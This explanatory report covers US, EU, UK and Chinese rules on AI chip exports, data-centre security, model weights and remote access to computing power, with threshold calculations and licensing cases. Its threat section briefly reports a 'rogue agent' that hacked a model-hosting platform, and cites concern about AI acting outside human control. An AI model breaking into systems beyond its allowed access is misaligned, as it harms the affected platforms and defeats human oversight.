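# How national rules govern the security of AI hardware and model deployment

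## What the rules protect and the kinds of law they use

Advanced AI depends on specialised processors, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, and on the files of numbers they produce by training models on those processors. Governments now treat both as matters of national security. The United States restricts who may buy the processors, the European Union regulates companies that put models on its market, the United Kingdom is extending its cybersecurity law to data centres, and China reviews AI services before the public can use them. These rules are spread across trade law, cybersecurity law, product regulation, public purchasing and voluntary agreements with companies, and none of the four has gathered them into a single statute. One company may fall under several kinds of rules at once.

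### What needs protecting, and from what

Four things need protection. An AI chip is a processor built or used to train and run AI models; US export rules call it an "advanced computing item". A data centre houses the chips and the networks, staff and software that determine who may use them. Model weights are the numbers learned in training. They can be stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without its developer's permission or safeguards. A deployed model is a model in service. Users reach it through its deployment environment, which consists of the hardware, software, network and access controls around it.

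These depend on one another. A rule that keeps chips out of a country achieves little if customers there can rent the same chips remotely, and strict controls on a public chatbot do not help once someone has copied its weights.

There are also four threats. Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user that its licence does not allow, for example through a reseller in a third country. Theft mainly threatens weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, whereas stolen hardware is noticeably missing. Tampering means altering a chip, its built-in software, the weights or the training data so that the system fails or serves the wrong party, and it can happen before the buyer takes delivery. The fourth threat is attack on or misuse of a running model, which requires no access to the hardware. An outsider may send inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, or an ordinary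 customer may use a working model to cause harm.

Some incidents do not fit neatly into this scheme. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, noted that the EU's new powers over AI models would begin days after a "rogue agent" from the American developer OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models. The intruder in that case was a running model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) accordingly lists AI acting outside human control among the risks of the most advanced models, alongside cyber offence and chemical or biological incidents.

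### Five kinds of instrument

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Sellers and later holders must get any required licence before the item moves. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015), even a company outside the United States may need American permission to pass an item on. The controls get their legal force from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets BIS prohibit unlicensed shipments and carries civil and criminal penalties.

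A chip export licence can also govern what happens at the data centre after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some chip sales to China possible, subject to conditions. Applicants must describe the receiving site's physical security and its know-your-customer procedures, meaning its checks on who its customers are, who owns them and what they will do.

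General cybersecurity law binds operators of important services, whether or not their work involves AI. It requires them to keep their systems secure for as long as the service runs and to report incidents. Regulators enforce it with inspections and fines. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive covers operators in critical sectors, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital components. In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make data centres above a certain capacity an essential service, according to a UK government policy paper. Their operators would have to notify the regulator, take proportionate security measures and report significant incidents.

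The Bill is not yet law. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the House of Commons considered amendments on 24 November 2026, and the House of Lords is due to take the Bill up again on 7 December. Operators will have time to prepare even after it passes because, as the law firm Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains, its provisions will start only through secondary legislation. The Bill has also become less general, with a government amendment of 19 October that deals specifically with AI cybersecurity incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

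AI-specific law applies because of what a model is or what someone uses it for. It binds the provider that develops a system or puts it on the market and, to a lesser degree, the organisation that deploys it. Most duties begin before deployment and continue while the system is in use. The EU's AI Act is the broadest example. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It bans some practices and places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as safety components in transport or software that sorts job applications. The Act also regulates general-purpose models and requires providers of the most capable class, those with "systemic risk", to secure the model and its infrastructure.

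The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models are already enforceable, but a package of amendments postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. Until then, a high-risk system in Europe is subject mainly to general cybersecurity and product law.

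A purchasing condition is a security requirement that a government writes into its own contracts. It binds only companies that want the government's business, and it applies before the award and for the life of the contract. A supplier that falls short loses the sale, and one that misstates its compliance may face a fraud claim. Governments can often impose such conditions without a new statute. FedRAMP, the programme through which the United States clears cloud services for federal agencies, is a long-standing example.

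Voluntary agreements bind those who sign, and the usual penalty for breaking one is damage to reputation. The main American example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" has been the administration's official name for all AI since that month). Muncaster (2026) reported in *Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories* that more than 60 organisations in Britain, including Microsoft UK and Vodafone, have signed a government Cyber Resilience Pledge.

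Some voluntary texts carry more weight because a binding law backs them. Over 180 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires them to label such content whether or not they sign. According to Help Net Security, signing gives a company a documented way to demonstrate compliance. A pledge without a law behind it offers no comparable incentive.

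### The authorities

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on US export licences, and its officials may carry out checks abroad before it issues a licence and after the goods arrive. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the US export regulations, officials abroad act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible, so a reluctant host government can make these checks difficult. BIS does not always set the policy it administers. Its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November 2026 rule on renting chips remotely.

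In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under the rules now in force on transparency and banned practices, the Office also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and those inside very large online platforms. National authorities supervise other systems, except those used by EU institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees.

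Each member state must appoint a market surveillance authority, which polices systems in use, and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that assess systems before use. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the market surveillance authority's powers include remote monitoring and access to data sets and source code.

Regulators may lack the capacity to enforce these rules. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list included only eight of 27 national contact points (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Those listed range from Italy's cybersecurity agency to Latvia's consumer protection body, which suggests that expertise will vary. At EU level, the model evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan. A unit of that size will probably have to get much of its information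 from providers' own documents and from the complaint and whistleblower channels that the AI Office has opened.

Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act and divides oversight among existing regulators. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee data centres under the Bill. The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, would receive incident reports from digital and managed service providers. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, would receive copies of notifications, but its role is to help and coordinate.

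China concentrates more of this authority in its central internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The agency coordinates enforcement of the Cybersecurity Law, runs security reviews of equipment bought for critical infrastructure, and reviews generative AI services before they open to the public. It shares parts of this work with the industry and public security ministries.

### The vocabulary of export control

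The United States controls AI chips through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Part 734 of the regulations defines three kinds of movement. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country.

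Shipping a server from California to a data centre in Malaysia is an export. If the data centre then sells the server to a firm in China, the sale involves a re-export. A sale to another Malaysian firm is an in-country transfer, even though nothing crosses a border. Goods that only pass through Malaysia on their way to China count as exports to China. Renting the server's computing power to a distant customer does not fit easily into any of these three categories, because the server neither moves nor changes owner. The November 2026 remote-access rule addresses that gap.

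These distinctions can determine which policy BIS uses to review a licence application. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts, while under a presumption of denial it refuses unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason. Since January 2026, certain chips have qualified for case-by-case review when a company exports them to China directly from the United States, but the presumption of denial still applies when they are sent from a third country.

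Many of the strictest rules refer to Country Group D:5, which *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes as the countries under a US arms embargo. China is among them, and the chip rules usually name Macau alongside the group. These rules also depend on ownership, so a subsidiary in Singapore whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China faces the same presumption of denial.

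Factories in Asia make most advanced chips, so the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) would have little effect if they covered only goods leaving the United States. They also cover American-origin items anywhere in the world, and foreign goods in which controlled American content exceeds a set share of the value, generally 25 per cent. Because a chip made in Taiwan may contain no American parts, the United States also uses the foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under the EAR because of the technology used to produce it.

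The rule applies to AI chips when three conditions are met. First, the item must be on the list of controlled advanced chips and computers. Second, it must be linked to the United States in one of two ways. Either it is the direct product of specified technology or software subject to the EAR, or it comes from a plant that is the direct product of specified American technology. A plant qualifies if even one major component is such a product, so a single essential machine can bring a whole factory's controlled output under US rules. Third, someone must know that the item is going to a destination the rule covers.

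That reach has grown. An earlier version covered destinations in three country groups, with exceptions, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The text in force in April 2026 covers "any location worldwide", and a parallel clause applies the same approach to model weights produced on controlled chips. Both changes date from a January 2025 package that BIS said four months later it would not enforce, so the rule may be applied more narrowly than it is written. An item that comes under the EAR is within BIS's jurisdiction, but other parts of the regulations determine whether a particular chip, destination and user require a licence.

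The table below shows what each instrument protects. A dash means that the instrument plays little direct part in protecting that item in the four main jurisdictions.

| Instrument | AI chip | Data centre | Model weights | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | US: exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, including many chips made abroad | US: licence conditions on site security and customer checks; remote-access rule | US: clause still in print, from the package BIS said it would not enforce | – |
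| General cybersecurity law | China: security review of equipment for critical infrastructure | EU: NIS2 Directive; UK: Bill not yet law; China: Cybersecurity Law | EU, UK and China: indirectly, through duties on operators that store them | EU: NIS2 and Cyber Resilience Act, where the operator or product is in scope; China: Cybersecurity Law |
| AI-specific law | – | EU: infrastructure behind models with systemic risk | EU: models with systemic risk | EU: AI Act; China: review before public release |
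| Purchasing condition | – | US: clearance of cloud services for federal agencies | – | US: contract terms for AI services sold to agencies |
| Voluntary agreement | – | UK: Cyber Resilience Pledge, for signatories' systems in general | – | US: White House Accord; EU: code of practice on AI-generated content |

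## Finding out whether an AI chip needs an export licence

Once a chip falls under the EAR, the exporter has to work out whether the sale needs a licence and how BIS is likely to treat the application. The exporter first classifies the chip, then identifies the destination and the buyer's owners, finds the policy that BIS applies to that combination, and assembles the evidence. Starting with the wrong speed figure can lead the exporter to apply under the wrong policy, and failing to look up the buyer's parent company can cause them to miss that the sale needs a licence.

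### Classifying the chip

The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item an Export Control Classification Number. AI chips belong to entry 3A090, and computers or circuit boards that contain them to 4A090. Some products, such as servers with strong encryption, were already on the list for other reasons. If they contain an AI chip, they go into separate paragraphs whose names end in ".z", and the chip rules apply to them as well. Exporters normally classify their own products but may ask BIS for a formal ruling.

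Classification under 3A090 depends mainly on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing power:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers processed

The basic step in AI computing multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The regulations count this step as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets usually do the same, so an exporter can take the advertised speed and multiply it by the bit length. The total includes every processing unit in the chip's package. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest result.

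Performance density relates that power to the chip's size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area (in square millimetres)

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area, which in practice means those from roughly the 16-nanometre generation onwards. Without this second measure, a buyer could get round a limit on TPP by combining many small, efficient chips.

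Entry 3A090 has an upper tier, paragraph .a, and a lower tier, paragraph .b. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets either of that tier's two tests.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

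Chips that their maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, such as gaming graphics cards, fall outside both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800. A third paragraph, .c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, falls just short of the lower tier. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 2.9. The H20 misses the tier's first test by 32 points of TPP and the second by 0.3 points of density. Nvidia's H200 and B200 and AMD's MI325X are stronger chips with TPPs well above 4,800, so their density makes no difference.

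| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | Neither |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 6,000 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | 3A090.a |

The table gives dense speeds, as the regulations require. Many AI chips can skip part of the work when a model contains zeros in a regular pattern, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting "sparse" speed, which is twice as high. An exporter who used the H200's sparse speed of 1,979 would calculate a TPP of about 31,700 and wrongly conclude that the chip was too powerful for the more lenient policy on sales to China, whose limit is 21,000. Other mistakes make a chip look weaker than it is. The B200 has two large dies in one package, and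 counting only one would give a TPP of 18,000, which is below the same limit.

A factory exporting advanced chips that it made for an outside designer may have only the designer's description of what they can do. Unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status, the factory must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. Chip packaging companies face the same presumption. There are several ways to rebut it, but according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS narrowed them in November 2026, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

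### How chips just under the limits changed the limits

The first version of entry 3A090, from October 2022, covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a similar adaptation of its next-generation chip. Both chips were legal to sell without a licence and still very useful for training large models.

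The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the original test with the two simpler paragraphs based on TPP and performance density. Communication speed no longer mattered, so the A800 and H800 came under control. The rule also created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, that lets exporters ship some less powerful or consumer chips abroad after notifying BIS.

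Chipmakers adapted again, and the H20 met the new limits by giving up most of the H200's computing speed while keeping most of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory. Memory bandwidth is often the bottleneck when a trained model answers users, so the H20 was better for that work than its TPP alone would indicate. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send the H20, or any chip with similar memory or communication bandwidth, to China. BIS can impose a requirement on a company this way without changing the control list, so an exporter who checks only the published thresholds can miss an obligation. Other companies may not know that the letter exists.

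Companies have complained that frequent revisions are hard to follow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 comments on its 2022 rule. One commenter thought only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and warned that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales out of caution. Another estimated that the rule affected tens of millions of components, software items and technologies. BIS disagreed that only a few experts could follow the rules, but it simplified the calculation and added five "red flags", or warning signs, to help exporters. It was less willing to give companies more time, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers and acquire key chipmaking equipment.

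### Identifying the destination and the owner

The destination-based licence requirement for chips in entry 3A090 applies only to countries in Country Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes), with exceptions for some close partners. D:4 includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil joined the list on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cites an unacceptable risk of diversion as the reason. The licence requirement applies to transfers within these countries as well as to shipments into them. The Secretary of Commerce can add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could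 face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

The rule exempts buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this requirement, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there needs one. The exemption probably spares BIS many licence applications, since American cloud companies are among the largest buyers, but it also gives them a speed advantage over local firms. It rests on the assumption that American owners will control their chips well. The reports may help BIS test that assumption, although they come from the companies themselves.

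The rule took effect on the day it was published, so exporters had little time to prepare. According to Morrison Foerster, a 30-day saving clause protects some shipments already on their way, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025. It removed the separate control entry for model weights but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

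The exporter must check who owns the buyer as well as the address on the order, because exports to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent need a licence wherever that company is located. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023, and confusion about it grew after 2025. As part of a worldwide scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to a different section of the regulations. When BIS announced that it would not enforce that scheme, some exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

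In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the licence requirement still applies to every destination outside the United States when the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany, although a German-owned firm there could buy the same chip without a licence. "Bona fide" data centre operators who otherwise comply with the regulations may keep using and servicing the chips they already have until BIS gives further notice, but BIS did not define "bona fide".

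Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, advised exporters and resellers not to treat the earlier non-enforcement announcement as a blanket safe harbour, and to check the corporate structure and headquarters of both the customer and the end user. They also noted that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that month that the announcement was a "rule" that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The practical effect was small because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

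An exporter may learn very little from the name on the purchase order. The buyer may be a new company in Singapore owned by a holding company elsewhere, which in turn belongs to a group headquartered in China, so the exporter has to trace the ownership to the ultimate parent. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters, factories and data centres are expected to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This inquiry is wider than the licence requirement. A minority Chinese shareholding does not make a company Chinese-headquartered, but the exporter is still expected to know about it.

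Exporters also have to check for companies on US restricted lists, such as the Entity List. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It soon suspended the change for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, exporters will then have to look for listed owners as well as Chinese headquarters. An exporter that records full ownership now will not have to repeat the search in January.

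### The review policy for China and Macau

If a sale needs a licence, the exporter next finds out which policy the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will use to review the application. For most of the time since 2023, applications to send AI chips to China have faced a presumption of denial. On 15 January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for a limited group of chips and transactions.

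A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits comfortably. The MI325X meets them narrowly, with a TPP about 90 below the limit, and the B200 fails both. The limits are so close to the MI325X's specifications that BIS probably set them with existing products in mind. The memory limit also addresses the weakness that the H20 had exposed. The rule counts every connection between the processor and its memory either as memory bandwidth or as bandwidth to other chips, so a designer cannot avoid the limit by moving memory out of the package.

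The rule also reduces the incentive to design a new chip just under the limits. BIS said the policy covers chips that were already commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. The detailed certifications contain no such cut-off date, but they cap export volume, which has a similar effect. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the chip's first American sale to the date of the application.

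BIS measures the cap in total TPP. Suppose a manufacturer has shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers. At 15,800 TPP each, they come to 1.58 billion TPP, so up to half of that, 790 million TPP or 50,000 chips, could go to China. A chip sold only in China would have a cap of zero. Because the cap rises with American sales, the manufacturer has an incentive to keep selling the chip in the United States. China could still receive many chips if American sales are very large.

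Case-by-case review is available only for direct exports from the United States to China or Macau. A Chinese company can therefore receive it for H200s delivered to Shanghai, while its subsidiary in Germany faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. Distributors in third countries may overlook the stricter policy on re-exports if they assume that the chip's classification alone determines the licensing rules, or that an American manufacturer's licence covers their own sale.

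The table shows how these rules apply to an H200 when no restricted company is involved and the buyer does not rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Such rentals would trigger a separate control on data centres' end use.

| Sale of an H200 | Result in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| From the United States to a Chinese company in Shanghai | Licence needed; case-by-case review if the exporter supplies the certifications |
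| From the United States to that company's subsidiary in Germany | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| From the United States to a German-owned company in Germany | No licence needed |
| From the United States to an American company's data centre in Malaysia | No licence needed, but the exporter must report the sale |
| From the United States to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia | Licence needed since 19 November 2026 |
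| From a distributor's stock in Singapore to Shanghai | Licence needed; presumption of denial |

The November 2026 rule left the January policy for China in place. None of the main changes BIS listed in the rule affects the TPP limit, the memory limit or the volume cap. Faisal (2026) reported on 4 December, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that Washington still allowed H200 sales to China case by case. Under case-by-case review, BIS can still refuse a licence. Even with an American licence, delivery may be blocked by China's own limits on buying these chips.

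### Assembling the application

An exporter who wants case-by-case review must attach a set of certifications or commit to supplying them before export. Otherwise, BIS applies the presumption of denial even if the chip is well below the limits. The exporter submits the certifications through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system.

As part of the evidence, the exporter gives the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, bandwidth to other chips, memory capacity and peak power use, and the number of units shipped to American customers. If the specifications have changed since launch, the exporter must explain why. This helps BIS spot a chip that someone has slowed down to qualify and that a buyer might be able to restore to full speed.

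An independent laboratory must then confirm the figures before the goods leave. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in any party to the sale beyond its fee. No company from a D:5 country or Macau may control it. Every shipment needs a review, but the laboratory may test a representative sample it chooses instead of every chip. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and exporters who use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another.

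Testing can establish how fast a chip is, but the certifications about supply are much harder to verify. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips. It must also show that they will not divert factory capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise produce equally or more advanced chips for American users. This requires judging what factories would have made without the Chinese order. Nvidia or AMD can use its own order books and production contracts, while a server reseller will probably need the manufacturer's help. BIS plans to check relevant parts of the certifications routinely, by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

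The last group of conditions concerns the buyer's site and its customers. The exporter must:

- describe the physical security at the place where the chips will be used;
- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that restricted parties will not receive remote access;
- obtain the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and pass them to BIS;
- list the intended remote users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.

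If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. The chip licence therefore restricts some transfers of model weights, even though BIS has since removed the separate control entry for them.

These conditions give BIS information that it would not get from an ordinary sale, but the exporter collects much of it from a buyer in China and may have little means of checking it. Meeting the conditions also takes considerable work. BIS expected the policy to add about 100 applications a year and estimated that its general application form takes about half an hour to complete. That half hour can hardly include gathering evidence on foreign factory capacity or a Chinese data centre's customers.

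The government collects money on these sales through an import tariff, not through the rule itself. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would take 25 per cent on H200 sales to China, and a proclamation of 14 January 2026 imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200 and MI325X. The tariff exempts chips imported for several domestic uses, such as American data centres. Factories in Taiwan make most of these advanced chips, but the January rule requires testing in the United States, so chips bound for China have to enter the country first and incur the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government chose to tax imports instead. An exporter has to include this cost in the price, but paying it does not improve the chances of getting a licence.

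### What the defence bill would change

BIS can tighten or relax the January policy by issuing another rule. Congress is considering putting part of it into law through the AI Overwatch Act, which its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, attached to the annual defence bill. That bill, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was awaiting a vote on 9 December 2026, so the AI Overwatch Act has not been enacted.

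The Act's most important change would affect Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Exporters can currently apply for a licence to send them to China and try to overcome the presumption of denial. The Act would require the Commerce Department to refuse these applications, and Faisal reported that the ban would last at least 18 months. During that time, the administration could not approve a sale even if it received an unusually strong application or changed its mind.

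Less advanced chips such as the H200 could still go to China under licence. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which summarises the Senate version, the Commerce Department would first have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on users and uses, or help unauthorised parties gain remote access. Exporters already certify most of these points to BIS, but the Act would make the department answerable to Congress for them. It would also rule out blanket approvals for exports to countries of concern.

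The measure looks likely to become law. House and Senate drafts released on 8 December contain identical export control language, according to *Dutch minister heads to Washington as MATCH Act joins US defence bill* (2026), and a vote could follow that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The language also includes the Chip Security Act, on verifying where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributed the recent momentum to criticism of Nvidia's chief executive from both parties, and to doubts about whether the company's leadership had complied with export control law. An exporter preparing an H200 application now may therefore find that BIS has to decide it under a different law from the one in force at filing.

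## Checking who uses a data centre's chips remotely

A shipment licence determines where a chip may go and who may receive it. A company that rents the chip over a network never receives it, and until November 2026 US export rules did not restrict most such rentals. A Chinese AI developer needed a licence to buy B200s for its own data centre in Malaysia but, on the usual reading of the rules, needed none to rent B200s that a Malaysian company already owned. BIS closed much of this gap with its remote-access rule, which requires chip sellers and data centres to find out who will use the chips remotely.

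### Why renting stayed open

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. It reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly allowed a company to let foreigners use a program on its American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

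That approach dealt with what a foreign user might take away. It suits AI training poorly, because the customer brings its own code and data, rents only computing power, and leaves with the trained model weights. The customer gets most of the benefit of a controlled chip without possessing one.

In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated large-scale computing power as a danger in itself. It argued that customers could use it to train and run models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because sales of the same chips to the same companies already needed a licence. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive had resigned a week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head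 of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

Wiley Rein concluded that the rule considerably narrows the old opinions but does not overturn them. BIS licenses the movement of chips to a data centre that will rent them out, and treats some changes in how a data centre uses its chips as a movement too, but it still does not license the rental itself. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia therefore seems to remain outside the new control, because nobody has exported those chips or transferred them within a foreign country.

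### When a data centre's customers create a licence requirement

Under the new control in section 744.24 of the EAR, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer covered items if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", so it covers one in Norway with a large Chinese customer. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead described the restrictions as applying to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes.

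The control covers the chips in both tiers of entry 3A090, the computers and circuit boards in 4A090, the related ".z" products, and associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately or the H20 chip, which falls just short of both tiers. A data centre equipped only with H20s can therefore serve Chinese customers without needing a licence under this section.

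Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials may infer that awareness when someone deliberately ignores or avoids the facts, so an exporter cannot protect itself by declining to ask a data centre about its customers. But the test applies at the time of the transaction. If a seller makes proper inquiries and finds no sign of large Chinese customers, and the data centre signs one a year later, responsibility then falls mainly on the data centre.

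BIS already applies the headquarters test to chip buyers. Under this test, a Chinese laboratory's subsidiary in Singapore counts, but a French company with Chinese engineers does not. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access and computing power provided "to or for" a company that meets the test, so a data centre cannot avoid the requirement by renting to an intermediary that passes the capacity on to such a company.

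### The threshold in chips

Computing power is "significant" when access exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the individual chips' TPP. The table uses the chips' dense 16-bit speeds.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Largest number within the threshold | Combined TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 758 | 11,994,592 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 573 | 11,982,576 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 11,988,000 |

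Operators commonly install these chips in servers of eight. A Chinese customer could rent 94 H200 servers without taking the data centre over the threshold, but a 95th would cross it. Rounding also matters near the threshold, so an operator that plans to stay below it needs a margin. Half of the H200's advertised sparse speed is 989.5 trillion operations per second, and using that figure instead of a rounded 989 means the 758th chip takes the total about 650 TPP over the threshold.

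This is a lot of computing power, but it is small for training a leading model. The EU presumes that a model belongs to its most capable class if training it took more than 10^25 operations. At 40 per cent of their dense 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for a large training job, 758 H200s would take just over a year to perform that many. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the time. A laboratory below the threshold can still run experiments, adapt an existing model or serve many users.

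How to count computing power across several customers is less clear. BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another for "companies". If a data centre rents 400 H200s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but their combined total of about 12.7 million TPP does. A cautious operator would add them together. Morrison Foerster identified the threshold and the method of aggregation as key subjects for comments to BIS.

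### Linked data centres

The threshold also applies across "linked data centres", because a company could easily avoid a limit on single buildings by dividing a cluster between two of them. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres are sites that pool resources over a network and spread work and copy data among themselves, so that they operate as a "unified whole".

Suppose that an operator rents 500 H200s in Johor and 400 in Kuala Lumpur to the same Chinese laboratory.

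| Arrangement | TPP available to the laboratory | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Johor alone | 7,912,000 | No |
| Kuala Lumpur alone, not linked | 6,329,600 | No |
| Both sites, linked | 14,241,600 | Yes |

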